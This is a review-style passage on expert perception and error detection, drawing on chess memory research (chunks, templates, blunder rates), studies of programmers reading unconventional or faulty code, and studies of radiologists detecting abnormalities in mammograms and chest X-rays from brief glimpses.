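Gobet and Simon proposed that a chunk that a player meets very often grows into a template, typically for a position reached after 10 or 15 moves of a familiar opening. The template has a fixed core of perhaps a dozen pieces, and open slots that may start with the usual arrangement in that opening as a default.

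*Five Seconds or Sixty?* (Gobet and Simon, 2000) shows a template that the authors' program learned. Its core specifies the locations of 13 pieces, including a white knight on c3 and a black bishop on g7. The template also has slots, some for a square and others for a type of piece. In the example position, the slot for g1 contains the white king, and the slot for a white rook contains e1. Five slots are filled, so the template represents 18 pieces as one unit in working memory.

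Slots can also be filled quickly. In the model, filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, adding information to an existing chunk takes two seconds, and creating a new chunk takes eight. A master who recognises the opening can therefore record several details of the present position during a five-second look, which is too short to create even one new chunk. Gobet and Simon argue that Ericsson and Kintsch's rival theory of long-term working memory predicts far better memory for random positions than players actually show.

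The program, CHREST, builds on EPAM, which Edward Feigenbaum and Simon wrote around 1960 to simulate how people learn verbal material. EPAM already used a discrimination network. CHREST simulates a gaze that takes in every square up to two away from the one it lands on, and sorts the pieces there through its network. If it finds a chunk, it either fills a slot in a template or places a pointer in a working memory with room for three chunks. It treats the largest chunk found so far as a hypothesis about the position and uses it to choose where to look next, so a recognised pattern directs attention, as in Klein's recognition-primed model.

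To test the model, Gobet and Simon showed 20 players chess positions on a computer screen for 1 to 60 seconds. Five were masters, eight were experts (the rank between master and Class A) and seven were Class A players. On the curves that best fitted the results, masters recalled 71% of the pieces after one second, experts 34% and Class A players 25%. Experts needed about ten seconds to do as well as masters did in one.

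CHREST, which models greater skill as a larger store of chunks, reproduced the human results closely. This fit is more convincing because the model's learning times came from older research on verbal learning rather than from chess. But a close fit shows only that these mechanisms could produce the results, and people might remember positions in some other way.

The experiment also helps explain Chase and Simon's failed prediction. A player can hold only about six real pieces in one hand and has to pause to pick up more, so the two-second rule splits a large chunk in two. On a screen, players usually placed three or four chunks, which were fewer and larger than those on a real board. *Chunks in expert memory*, which compared real boards with screens directly, reports no more than three chunks in most cases.

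### From remembering a position to noticing a problem

Participants in these experiments had to remember positions, but they didn't have to say whether anything was wrong with them. Suppose White has just left a bishop where Black can take it without losing anything in return. The pawn chains and castled kings are still in place, so a master could probably rebuild the whole position from memory, including the bishop, as easily as any other. To spot the mistake, the master also has to notice that nothing defends the bishop.

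Some chunks may help with this because they group attacking pieces together. Chase and Simon picked out the 18 strongest attacks in the positions they showed a chess master. For 11 of these attacks, the master recalled at least two of the attacking pieces in the same chunk, but that chunk rarely included the pieces under attack. These figures come from one player.

Stored patterns can also hide a problem. After a first burst of confident placements, Chase and Simon's players slowed down and made more mistakes. They often seemed to be working out where pieces ought to stand, and the master did this most. De Groot had pointed out that players could get more than 44% of the pieces right just by setting up the average position from master games. Someone who fills gaps this way may put a misplaced piece on its usual square without noticing that it was somewhere else.

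When a template's default conflicts with what the player sees, the observation replaces the default. This is the closest CHREST comes to an expectancy violation, an observation that conflicts with what the recognised situation predicts. But CHREST replaces the default only as a step in storing the position, and does not mark the piece as suspicious.

Reingold and colleagues came closer to testing detection. In their first experiment, 8 experts, 8 intermediate players and 16 novices watched two versions of a position alternate, one second each, with a brief blank in between. One piece kept changing type but not colour, and the player had to find it. People are bad at tasks like this. Experts found the change faster than intermediate players and novices did on positions from real games, although the task required no knowledge of chess.

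The researchers also measured how much of the board players took in at once. They tracked each player's gaze and replaced every piece outside a circular window around it with a grey blob. Then they found the smallest window that didn't slow the player down. On real positions, experts took in a far larger area than intermediate players or novices.

In a second experiment, 40 other people saw a three-by-three board with a king and one or two potential attackers, and had to say whether the king was in check. Experts took 0.86 seconds on average, intermediate players 1.09 and novices 1.21, with error rates of 1.3%, 2.6% and 3.7%. Experts answered without moving their eyes from the empty central square in 16% of trials, compared with fewer than 2% for novices. When experts did move their eyes, they looked at the spaces between pieces more often than the others did. Chunking theory would predict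 this if experts perceive the attacker and the king as one unit.

Some trials used letters, such as K for king, instead of the usual chess symbols. Experts and intermediate players needed fewer fixations with the familiar symbols than with letters, while novices needed about the same number. Reingold and colleagues conclude that experience accounts for at least part of the experts' advantage. Bilalić, Langner and colleagues (2010), in *Mechanisms and Neural Basis of Object and Pattern Recognition*, likewise found that chess experts outdid novices only on a search task that involved chess. In the Reingold study, however, the experts' lead in speed and accuracy did not shrink reliably when letters replaced the symbols. That study also gives only overall error rates, which don't separate missed checks from false alarms.

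Check is among the simplest threats in chess, and the players knew they were looking for it. Most bad moves are harder to spot, because nobody tells the player what to look for and the damage may not appear until several moves later.

### Recognition or search

To see such damage in advance, a player may have to search, which means imagining the moves that could follow. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued in 1985 that search, general knowledge and evaluation are the basis of chess skill, and denied that pattern recognition was important. In *Pattern recognition makes search possible* (1998), Gobet and Simon accepted that the chunking theory had underestimated the size of chunks and how much players store in long-term memory, but said that templates dealt with both problems. They rejected his other criticisms.

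If chess skill depends mostly on recognition, strong players should lose little of it when they have to move fast. In 1988, Klein and two colleagues compared speed chess with normal games and found only a small loss. But they relied on subjective ratings by two grandmasters, and these ratings did not distinguish masters from much weaker players even in normal games. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon used Garry Kasparov's results instead. When Kasparov played about half a dozen opponents at once, with little time for each move, his rated skill was only slightly lower than in tournaments.

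In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a powerful chess program to count mistakes in hundreds of games by the same 23 grandmasters. According to Chabris's summary in *Selected Publications*, the grandmasters had about three minutes per move in classical games and less than 30 seconds in rapid games. They played blindfold games at about the rapid speed, without seeing the pieces. A blunder was generally a move at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice, a difference that players consider enough to win a game.

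The rapid and blindfold games came from a yearly tournament in Monaco. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, rechecked them with a stronger program and added the 2002 to 2007 tournaments.

| Blunders per 1,000 moves | Classical | Rapid | Blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chabris and Hearst, Monaco 1993–1998 and matching classical games | 5.02 | 6.85 | 7.63 |
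| Jeremic and colleagues, Monaco 1993–1998 | – | 7.21 | 9.02 |
| Jeremic and colleagues, Monaco 2002–2007 | – | 5.84 | 8.42 |

Many blunders are mistakes the player failed to notice before moving, so these counts are a closer measure of error detection than recall scores are. When the grandmasters had less than a sixth of the time, their blunders rose from 5.02 to 6.85 per 1,000 moves, an increase of 36.5%. Chabris and Hearst took this as evidence that search matters more than chunking theorists had claimed. Gobet drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that the increase should have been larger if skill depended mainly on search.

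Neither conclusion is secure. Gobet concedes that nobody can call the increase large or small without a precise prediction or the blunder rates of weaker players. A grandmaster can also look ahead in thirty seconds, so rapid games don't isolate recognition. And counting blunders ignores the small errors that Gobet thinks probably lose more games at the top level. Chabris and Hearst wrote a rebuttal in 2005, but neither it nor Gobet's reply appeared in a journal.

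Grandmasters have an outstanding memory for positions, but they still seem to make more mistakes when they have to rely on it. Chabris and Hearst found no reliable difference between rapid and blindfold play, which suggested that grandmasters hardly need to see the board, but the newer counts make this doubtful. In the games from 2002 to 2007, grandmasters made 44% more blunders per move when they played blindfold. In the older games, Jeremic and colleagues found a reliable difference per move but not per game. These gaps may understate the difficulty of blindfold play, because blindfold players may choose safer moves.

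Both sides accept that players recognise patterns and search. Gobet's computer model SEARCH combines the two by repeating recognition at every imagined position. A player who considers winning a pawn with a rook might picture the board afterwards, recognise that their own king is shut in behind its pawns with the back row unguarded, and drop the idea. When the model has 150,000 chunks, 62% of the moves in its search come from templates, 23% from chunks and 15% from rules of thumb.

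*Perception in chess and beyond* recounts another objection, which Linhares and Freitas raised in 2010. They argued that experts see similarities of meaning between positions that look different, and that chunks and templates cannot capture these similarities. Template theory does allow some abstraction, since Gobet proposes in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997) that players can search among templates as well as moves. But if Linhares and Freitas are right, a master could recognise a familiar danger even where the pieces and squares match no stored pattern.

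## When material is scrambled or breaks convention

Chess masters keep a small part of their memory advantage when the pieces stand on random squares, although textbooks often say they lose all of it. In 1996, Gobet and Simon combined 13 studies of random positions and found that stronger players still remembered more pieces than weaker ones. The difference is small enough for a single experiment to miss, but it matters for explaining expertise because random positions contain none of the large arrangements that masters know from real games.

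### A small advantage survives

In *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (2016), Sala and Gobet looked for the same effect outside chess. They collected 45 studies in which people of different skill levels tried to recall shuffled material from their own field, such as musical notes, bridge hands or lines of code. The more skilled people did better in 49 of the 55 comparisons in these studies.

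In the 28 samples where it could be calculated, with 903 participants in all, the correlation between skill and recall averaged .41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Small studies with weak results seem to be missing from the literature, and a standard correction for this lowers the average to .29. If there were equal numbers of experts and novices and each group's scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of .41 would mean that a randomly chosen expert outscores a randomly chosen novice about 74% of the time, and .29 would mean about 67%.

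Before correction, the average was .69 for music, .42 for games and .36 for programming. It was not reliably above zero for sports or for a mixed group of other fields, which had three samples each.

Chunking theory predicts this modest advantage. Shuffling breaks up the large arrangements, but small patterns still turn up by chance, such as two pawns side by side, and a player who has stored more chunks is more likely to recognise one. Suppose, for illustration, that each stored chunk has a 1 in 50,000 chance of appearing in a given random position. A master with 100,000 chunks would recognise two per position on average, while a novice with 1,000 would recognise one in every 50 positions. Two chunks of three pieces each would help the master a little, but far less than the larger chunks in a real position.

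Theories that rely only on large structures predict that experts have no advantage on random positions. A schema might let a master summarise a real position as a certain Italian opening with White pressing on the white squares, but no such summary fits pieces scattered at random. Theories in which experts take in the position as a whole make the same prediction, because a random position has no meaningful whole. Both kinds of theory can explain why most of the advantage disappears, but not why some remains. Sala and Gobet conclude that experts use small chunks as well as larger structures.

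Strong chess players keep their lead when researchers take wrongly placed pieces into account, which suggests that experts don't do better simply because they guess more. Better working memory is also an unlikely explanation, because the experts in many of these studies were older than the novices, and working memory declines with age.

### Shuffled programs

The six programming samples in Sala and Gobet's average, with 222 people in total, show an advantage for experts in recalling shuffled lines of code. Reviews of programming research used to claim, like the chess textbooks, that experts had no advantage on scrambled material. Détienne's *Expert Programming Knowledge*, for example, cites a 1976 experiment by Ben Shneiderman in which experts recalled programs better than novices when the lines were in order, but not when they were shuffled.

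However, these samples are a weak test of chunking theory. The theory's prediction applies mainly when people see the material for less than about eight to ten seconds, before they have time to form new chunks. Only one of the six programming studies kept to this limit. The others gave people between 20 seconds and 10 minutes, which is long enough to work out what some of the lines do.

Shuffling a program also leaves much more intact than shuffling a chess position. Researchers usually move whole lines, so any programmer can still see that a line such as `Count := Count + 1` counts something. Experts may even put parts of the program back together. Détienne describes a 1981 experiment in which Beth Adelson asked people to recall program lines presented in random order. Novices grouped lines with similar syntax, while experts grouped lines that served the same function or followed a similar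 procedure. Grouping lines as the experts did requires knowledge of how programs work, so large structures could account for some of their advantage on shuffled code.

### How much structure is left

In 1998, Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang built a rival theory around this kind of leftover structure. They proposed that experts remember more than novices to the extent that the material keeps structure that is relevant to the experts' goals and that they have learned to use. In chess the goal is to win, so relevant structure includes which pieces attack or defend one another. The theory is based on the structure of the material and leaves open how experts store what they know.

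Vicente and Wang suspected that masters' advantage on random positions came from the way researchers made the positions. The usual method is to take the pieces from a real game and move them to random squares. This keeps the normal mix of pieces, including two kings and plenty of pawns, and a player who knows that mix can use it. If this explains the advantage, more thorough shuffling should remove it.

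Gobet and Andrew Waters tried several ways of shuffling the board, including one that gave every piece the same chance of being selected, so the board no longer had the normal mix of pieces. Stronger players still remembered more. Sala and Gobet conclude that this advantage does not depend on the method of shuffling. This is good evidence against Vicente and Wang's explanation of the results with random chess positions, though it comes from their opponents and covers only chess.

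For most other material, the two theories are hard to tell apart, because removing structure usually removes recognisable chunks as well. Sala and Gobet's explanation of the high figure for music resembles Vicente and Wang's reasoning. In several of the music experiments, people had to recall only five notes, each in one of nine positions on the stave. There are far fewer ways to arrange five notes than 25 chess pieces, so the "random" music was probably less random than the random chess positions.

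### Working programs that break conventions

Reviewers seldom read shuffled lines. They are more likely to see code that works but does something in an unusual way. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that expert programmers have two kinds of knowledge that are harder to apply to such code. The first is plans, which are schemas for common pieces of a program, such as adding up a series of numbers. The second is rules of discourse, which are conventions for combining plans. For example, a variable (a named place where a program stores a value) should have a name that reflects its purpose.

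Plans and conventions let a programmer predict code before seeing it. Détienne had experienced programmers read programs one instruction at a time and say what they expected elsewhere in the program. When they saw a whole-number variable called `I`, they inferred that it was a counter and that the program would contain a loop. When they saw `I := 1`, which sets the variable to 1, they expected `I := I + 1` later on.

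An experiment from 1983 shows how such expectations can mislead. Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, gave programmers a short program with one line missing and asked for the line that most reasonably completed it. They did not say what the program was for. One version, slightly simplified, looked like this:

```
Sum := -99999
____________________
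repeat
    read Num
    Sum := Sum + Num
    Count := Count + 1
until Num = 99999
Average := Sum / Count
```

The program averages the numbers a user types in, and the user types 99999 to finish. The missing line sets the starting value of `Count`. The loop adds and counts the final 99999 before it stops, so `Sum` starts at −99999 to cancel the extra value, and `Count` has to start at −1 to cancel the extra item. Most programmers would expect `Count := 0`, because counts normally start at zero.

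Suppose the user types 4, 6 and 99999. The sum is 10. If the count starts at −1, it ends at 2 and the average is correctly 5. If the count starts at 0, it ends at 3, and the program doesn't crash but reports an average of 3.33, a wrong answer that doesn't look absurd.

Only 3 of the 44 programmers who saw this version filled in the line correctly, taking about four minutes on average. Another 47 saw a conventional version, in which `Sum` started at 0 and the loop skipped the final 99999. The expected line, `Count := 0`, was correct in that version, and 37 of them gave it. Programmers counted as "advanced" if they had finished at least two semesters of programming, and the experiment had no novices for comparison.

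Soloway and Ehrlich's 1984 experiments added that comparison. Davies (1992) describes them in detail in *Knowledge restructuring and the development of expertise in computer programming*. They wrote conventional and unconventional versions of several programs. All of the programs ran, and in most cases both versions computed the same values. In one unconventional program, a variable called `LeastLetter` stored the letter nearest the end of the alphabet. In another, the code used a loop for a step that would happen at most once.

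Novices and experts filled in missing lines as before. Averaged over both versions, experts were right 61% of the time and novices 48%. Experts clearly outperformed novices on the conventional programs, but the two groups did not differ reliably on the unconventional ones. According to Détienne, experts tended to give the conventional answer even where it was wrong, which suggests that they were relying on their plans. Experts' scores also dropped more than novices' did, which would not be expected if the unconventional programs were simply harder for everyone.

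In a second experiment, experts saw each program three times and tried to write it down word for word, adding to or correcting their answer each time. The conventional and unconventional versions of a program differed only in a few critical lines. Experts recalled more of these lines from the conventional versions, and recalled them earlier. This fits the idea that plans help programmers store programs in memory. The opposite result was also plausible, because a surprising line might stand out.

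Experts did worse with unconventional programs than the results for shuffled programs might suggest, even though the lines of an unconventional program are still in an order that works. But recalling lines and filling in a blank are very different tasks, so the results don't show that breaking a convention does more harm than shuffling.

### When experience makes a wrong answer likelier

More recent work found that experience usually helps with odd code, but not always. Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, asked 162 people to predict the exact output of ten short Python programs. The participants averaged two years of Python experience, and 94 had a year or less. Every program ran without errors, but the researchers didn't tell the participants this.

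People with more Python experience were generally more accurate, except on one program. It picked out certain numbers from each of two lists, printed these shorter lists, and then printed the numbers that the two original lists had in common. The correct last line was [8, 9, 0], but 22% of people answered [8], the only number that the shorter lists had in common. Each extra year of Python experience multiplied the odds of this mistake by 1.44. One participant explained afterwards that comparing the shorter lists had seemed like the next logical step.

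Experience had the opposite effect when the program defined and used its functions in different orders. This slowed people with no experience by about 21 seconds, but each year of Python experience reduced the delay by about seven seconds. Hansen and colleagues point out that real programs often define functions out of order, so experienced programmers have learned not to rely on the order. They have had less reason to learn that a program may not use lists it has just produced.

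Other conventions misled people, and experience made no reliable difference. Python ignores blank lines, but when two of them came before the last line in a loop, 59% of people misread which lines the loop repeated, compared with 15% when there was no gap.

These results suggest that whether experience helps or hurts experts in handling a surprise depends on which surprises they have met before. But the finding that experience can hurt rests mainly on one wrong answer to one program, and the researchers tested many possible effects, so it needs to be replicated.

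### Faults in ordinary-looking programs

None of the material so far contained an error that people had to find. But reviewers often face a program that looks conventional and has a fault.

| Material | Example | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Chess pieces on random squares, program lines in random order | Recall |
| Sound but unconventional | A count that correctly starts at −1 | Filling in a missing line, recall, predicting output |
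| Ordinary-looking but faulty | A total that adds the wrong variable | Choosing the best code fragment, finding and correcting errors |

If a programmer had filled in the blank in the averaging program with `Count := 0`, a reviewer who relied only on convention would object to `Sum := -99999`, which is correct, and accept `Count := 0`, which is the error. In signal detection terms, these would be a false alarm and a miss.

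The same code can be correct or faulty depending on what its author meant. *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024) gives an example with two "if" conditions and one "else", which sets what happens when a condition is false. The indentation suggests that the "else" belongs to the first condition, but the computer attaches it to the second. The code is merely confusing if the author meant the second condition, but if the author meant the first, the code is wrong and the indentation hides the error.

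Recall is a poor substitute for measuring whether people find such errors. Davies tested two groups of 24 students on their recall of Basic programs, before and after one group took an optional course in program design. Both groups also took the same programming course. Afterwards, the group that took the design course recalled more of the lines that carried the program's plans, but did not do reliably better than the other group on a test of finding and fixing errors. With groups this small, the test could have missed a modest difference.

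In another of Davies's experiments, 45 novice, intermediate and expert programmers ranked three code fragments by how well each completed a program. In a program that calculated square roots, the best fragment made negative numbers positive, since the program could not take the square root of a negative number. Another fragment made positive numbers negative. Across all the programs that tested plans, intermediates and experts mostly preferred the correct fragment, while novices chose each kind about equally often. Experts were also faster than intermediates. This task is closer to error detection, but people could compare the fragments side by side, which reviewers usually can't do. It also doesn't separate knowledge of convention from the ability to spot faults, because the best fragment was both conventional and correct.

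Davies also measured error detection directly, with 72 students who had at least 18 months' experience with Basic. Half were computer science students who had taken a course in program design. The other half studied finance, accountancy or engineering and had no design training. The students read programs based on the task of calculating average rainfall, each with two seeded errors. They had 1.4 minutes to mark the errors and then five minutes to correct them.

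Some errors broke a plan. In one program, the line that should have added each new number to the total added the count instead (`Sum = Sum + Count`). The line looks like a normal running total, so a reader has to know what the total is for to spot the error. Other errors sent the computer to the wrong line of the program, or were typos such as `Sun` for `Sum`.

Overall, the students with design training found and corrected 56% of the errors and the others 54%. But the trained students did better on errors in plans and worse on the rest. Davies suggests that the training focused their attention on plans at the expense of other kinds of error. If so, knowing how a program should be organised helps people catch faults in ordinary-looking code but can also lead them to overlook a simple slip.

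The groups came from different degree courses, so they differed in more than design training, and the study did not compare experts with novices. The students also knew that every program had exactly two errors, whereas reviewers never know how many there are. Students got credit only for errors they both found and corrected. Davies does not report how often students marked correct lines as errors, so the trained students may have scored better on plan errors because they were more willing to flag anything that looked like a broken plan.

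## Radiologists who see a mammogram for half a second

A programmer has to read a program line by line, but a radiologist can see a whole X-ray at once. In 1975, Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine tested how much radiologists take in this way by showing them chest X-rays for a fifth of a second, too short a time to move their eyes to anything suspicious. The radiologists still detected about 70% of the abnormalities. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) gives their sensitivity (d′) as 1.0, compared with 2.5 when radiologists could look for as long as they liked.

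### A first impression, then a closer look

Kundel and Nodine explained such results with what became the global-focal search model. A radiologist first takes in the whole image and compares it with schemas of how normal and abnormal images look. Anything that departs from the schemas stands out as a "perturbation". The radiologist then turns the fovea, the small part of the eye that sees fine detail, towards each perturbation to check it. For example, a pale patch in one lung might stand out, and a closer look might show that it is only a blood vessel crossing a rib. The radiologist can repeat this cycle until the evidence seems sufficient.

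Other versions change the timing. In Richard Swensson's two-stage model, a first filter picks out candidates, which the radiologist then judges deliberately. In Kundel's later holistic model, the radiologist keeps using the overall impression while searching, so it can draw attention to something new at any point. Novices haven't developed this fast way of seeing and rely mainly on slow searching.

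Eye tracking gives these models some support. *Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018) reports that experts looked directly at 67% of the cancers in a set of mammograms within the first second. *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception* reports that experts found 71% of lesions within 25 seconds, while novices took 40 seconds to find 46%. The experts looked directly at only 15–20% of the image on average. They were also less accurate when they saw an X-ray one section at a time. But experts may look in the right places partly because they know where disease usually occurs, which would not require an overall impression of the image.

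What radiologists have learned doesn't make them better at searching in general. They were no better than novices at finding the cartoon character Waldo in a crowd.

### An impression without a location

The first impression can guide the eyes only if it contains some information about where the abnormality is. Karla Evans, Jeremy Wolfe and their colleagues proposed that radiologists also pick up a gist that contains no information about location. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) explain the difference with two everyday scenes. Someone who glimpses a kitchen knows roughly where to look for the toaster. After a glimpse of a shelf of textbooks, the same person could guess that it holds no romance novels, but not where to find a particular book.

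In one experiment in Evans, Haygood and Cooper (2016), *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, radiologists saw 120 mammograms of a single breast for half a second each. They judged whether each was abnormal and then clicked on a blank outline of the breast to show where the abnormality had been. They told abnormal images from normal ones with a d′ of 1.16, but they located the abnormality no more often than chance, about 6% of the time.

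Some of the images showed the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other breast. Radiologists could also tell these from normal images, with a d′ of 0.59, although the images contained no lesion to locate. In another experiment, radiologists did better than chance with small patches of tissue that did not include the lesion. Evans and colleagues concluded that radiologists respond to statistical properties of the whole image.

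Nobody knows exactly what those properties are. Breast density, which raises the risk of cancer, correlates only weakly with radiologists' half-second ratings. Radiologists also don't need to compare the two breasts, since they succeed when they see only one. Fine detail seems to matter most. Raat and colleagues report that d′ fell from 1.06 to 0.26 when they blurred away the fine detail, but only to 0.96 when they removed the coarse shading.

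### Signs of cancer two years early

Brennan and colleagues tested whether this gist is present before a cancer becomes visible. They recruited 23 specialists, nearly all of them radiologists, at a breast imaging conference and showed each one 200 mammograms in random order, each of a single breast. A cross drew their gaze to the centre of the screen, the mammogram appeared for half a second, and a white shape like the breast replaced it. The specialists then had as long as they wanted to rate, from 0 to 100, whether they would recall the patient.

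Forty of the images were normal and came from women who were still free of cancer two years later. The other 160 fell into four groups of 40, and the researchers compared each group with the normal images.

| Images | Median AUC | Lowest and highest reader |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cancer | 0.81 | 0.65–0.92 |
| Healthy breast opposite a cancer | 0.64 | 0.48–0.73 |
| Two years before diagnosis, with signs that screening missed | 0.65 | 0.48–0.75 |
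| Two years before diagnosis, with no visible signs | 0.56 | 0.45–0.67 |

These medians come from the readers' individual scores. The article's text swaps the two middle ones, but they are nearly equal anyway.

The group did reliably better than guessing in all four comparisons. The last result is the most surprising and also the weakest, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Twenty of the 23 readers scored above 0.5 on it, though many only slightly.

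The small effect remained when Brennan and colleagues removed the two images that readers had rated most suspicious, so those two alone did not produce it. Breast density did not differ reliably between the groups. There was also no reliable link between the ratings and the lesion's size or its distance from the centre of the screen. If readers had just happened to glimpse the lesion, large and central ones should have got higher ratings. But this check used the average ratings of only the two best readers and 40 images per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate link.

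Readers who did better on the images without visible signs of cancer also tended to do better on those with visible cancer (a correlation of 0.59). Brennan and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability is related to expertise. However, both scores came from half-second glimpses, so the correlation doesn't show that these readers are better radiologists in normal practice.

### Detection with a rough location

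Carrigan and colleagues doubted that radiologists who detect a lump have no idea where it is. A radiologist who clicks just outside a lump gets no credit for locating it, and scoring no better than chance does not prove that a radiologist has no information about the location.

Twelve experienced readers viewed 160 mammograms, half of which contained a single mass. Half of the breasts were dense, which makes a mass hard to see, and half were fatty, which makes it stand out. After each image, the readers said whether there was a mass and clicked on where it had been. Random clicks would have landed on the mass 4.4% of the time.

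| Tissue and viewing time | Sensitivity (d′) | Detected masses located exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Fatty, a quarter of a second | 2.39 | 35% |
| Fatty, one second | 2.31 | 55% |
| Dense, a quarter of a second | 0.44 | 11% |
| Dense, one second | 0.82 | 24% |

Readers located masses more often than expected by chance in all four conditions. Many of the wrong clicks were close to the mass, and counting near misses as correct raised the 11% to 20%, compared with 9% expected by chance. In one image, three readers clicked on the same harmless feature, which suggests that they got the right answer for the wrong reason.

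Guessing can also look like detection without location. Suppose a reader wrongly reports a mass in 30% of normal images, and correctly reports one in 10 of 20 images that have one. If the reader saw *k* of the masses and guessed at the same 30% rate on the others, then *k* + 0.3 × (20 − *k*) = 10, so *k* is about 5.7. The other 4.3 correct answers would be lucky guesses, and the reader would click in the wrong place after most of them. Carrigan and colleagues reasoned similarly and found that guesses could account for all the apparent cases of detection without location in dense breasts. In fatty breasts there may have been a few more cases than guessing would produce, but too few to analyse.

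*Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* also reports that nodules in X-rays shown for a fifth of a second drew radiologists' attention to their location, even when the nodules were irrelevant to the task. This did not happen with people who had no radiological training.

The two groups used different images, which may explain much of the conflict between their results. Evans and colleagues included distortions of breast structure with no clear edge, while Carrigan and colleagues used only distinct masses and had more experienced readers. Carrigan and colleagues also accept that their result doesn't explain how radiologists can respond to a healthy breast, where there is no mass to locate. Radiologists probably get both kinds of impression, a rough location when there is a distinct mass and a vaguer sense of abnormality when there isn't.

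### A learned ability

People without training don't seem to get this impression. Raat and colleagues tested 23 psychology students, who first saw a short presentation on how mammograms work and what common abnormalities look like. The students then rated 80 mammograms in each of two sessions, one with half a second per image and the other with no time limit. Their overall sensitivity was not reliably above zero in either session. They rated the images from women who later developed cancer as more normal than the normal ones, apparently because those images happened to show less dense tissue.

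Radiologists did better than chance under both conditions, and extra time made no consistent difference to them either. This comparison is less reliable, because 16 radiologists saw images of both breasts for half a second while 11 others saw single breasts with no time limit. People with no time limit were also told to go by their first impression and not to search the image in detail. Radiologists in that condition averaged 5.5 seconds per image and students 4.2, so the study doesn't show what either group could have found by looking carefully.

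People can develop some of this ability quickly. In *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, 20 people with no medical training practised briefly on microscope images of tissue. Afterwards they could detect abnormal images better than chance after seeing each for half a second. This suggests that radiologists' ability isn't just an unusual gift they had before choosing the profession, though years of practice presumably make them much better at it.

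### Upside-down X-rays and single nodules

Turning an X-ray upside down keeps every detail but disrupts the familiar arrangement, much as shuffling the pieces disrupts a chess position. People find upside-down faces unusually hard to recognise, which psychologists often take as evidence that people normally see a face as a whole.

Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, showed chest X-rays to 16 radiologists and 18 final-year medical students for either 200 or 500 milliseconds. Half of the X-rays were upside down. The students were guessing in every condition. The radiologists always did better than chance, but clearly worse when the X-rays were upside down. The longer viewing time improved their performance on upright X-rays, to a d′ of about 1.5, but not on upside-down ones. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the extra 300 milliseconds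 allowed one or two more glances, which refined the first impression only when the layout was familiar.

In a second experiment, a red star marked a spot on the screen for one second before the X-ray appeared, and participants then said whether the tissue at that spot contained a nodule. Even the students now did better than chance. Radiologists were still ahead, but by about 0.6 in d′ rather than about 1.0, and turning the X-ray upside down no longer worsened their performance. The layout of the whole image seems to matter much less once someone has pointed to the suspicious spot.

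The contrast may be partly due to the choice of target. Nodules are small and fairly uniform, so they may look much the same either way up, while the first experiment included larger and less regular problems such as pneumonia. Bilalić and colleagues acknowledge that more complex lesions might have produced a different result. Inversion may also hurt radiologists' performance because they are used to one orientation, whether or not they see the image as a whole.

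### Three kinds of miss

Radiologists also miss abnormalities when they have plenty of time. In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Dennis Carmody used eye tracking to divide missed lung nodules into three kinds:

- **Search:** the radiologist's gaze never came close to the nodule.
- **Recognition:** the gaze passed over the nodule, but too briefly for the radiologist to have examined it.
- **Decision:** the gaze stayed on the nodule for about as long as it does on nodules that radiologists report, but the radiologist did not report it.

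About 30% of the misses were search failures, 25% recognition failures and 45% decision failures. So the radiologists had looked at most of the nodules they missed.

A code reviewer can fail in the same three ways. The engineer who has to check 34 files might stop before reaching the one with the old discount, read past the line that multiplies a price by 0.9, or notice the line and decide that it must be there for a reason. A fixed reading order would help only with the first. Practice with examples of the fault should help with the second. The third may come from too strict a criterion for calling something an error, which people tend to adopt when errors are rare.

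The division relies on gaze to show what a person has processed, but gaze is only a rough guide. *The Holistic Processing Account* cites evidence that experts can detect some nodules 15 degrees away from where they are looking. A radiologist could therefore notice a nodule from the corner of the eye and dismiss it, and the miss would be counted as a failure of search. A long look is also ambiguous, because the radiologist may have been studying a rib that crosses the nodule.

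### Does the first glance guide the search?

Damien Litchfield and Tim Donovan tested whether a first glance tells experts where to look. They showed experts and novices a medical image for a quarter of a second, then let them search the same image through a small window that moved with their gaze. *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception* calls the study pivotal because the preview did not make either group more accurate. Sometimes they did worse than after seeing a meaningless pattern. Experts searched chest X-rays slightly more efficiently after a preview, but the difference could have been due to chance.

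According to the review, experts normally keep taking in the whole image as they search, and the window prevented this. A radiologist who can see only a small circle can't compare a suspicious spot with the tissue around it. This explanation fits Kundel's later model and the improvement that Bilalić and colleagues found with longer viewing, but not a model in which radiologists form an overall impression only once, before they search. However, if experts can take in the whole image at any time, it is harder to design an experiment that could prove the theory wrong. The review describes the field's ideas of holistic processing as somewhat vague and inconsistent.

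*Contributions of global and local processing on medical image perception* (Park, Azer and colleagues, 2023) tried to separate the two processes mathematically. The researchers showed 40 mammograms to each of 26 people at a radiology congress, half of whom had experience with medical images. Each image appeared for half a second and then again for 2.5 seconds, and people gave a confidence rating after each view.

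The model treats an overall impression as a matter of degree, which produces a curved ROC, and spotting a particular lesion as all or nothing. Someone who has really found a lesion can report it without adding false alarms, so spotting lesions raises the left end of the curve, where the false-alarm rate is zero. On the first view, experienced people's advantage came mostly from the overall impression. On the second view they improved further, mostly by spotting particular lesions, while the overall impression stayed about the same.

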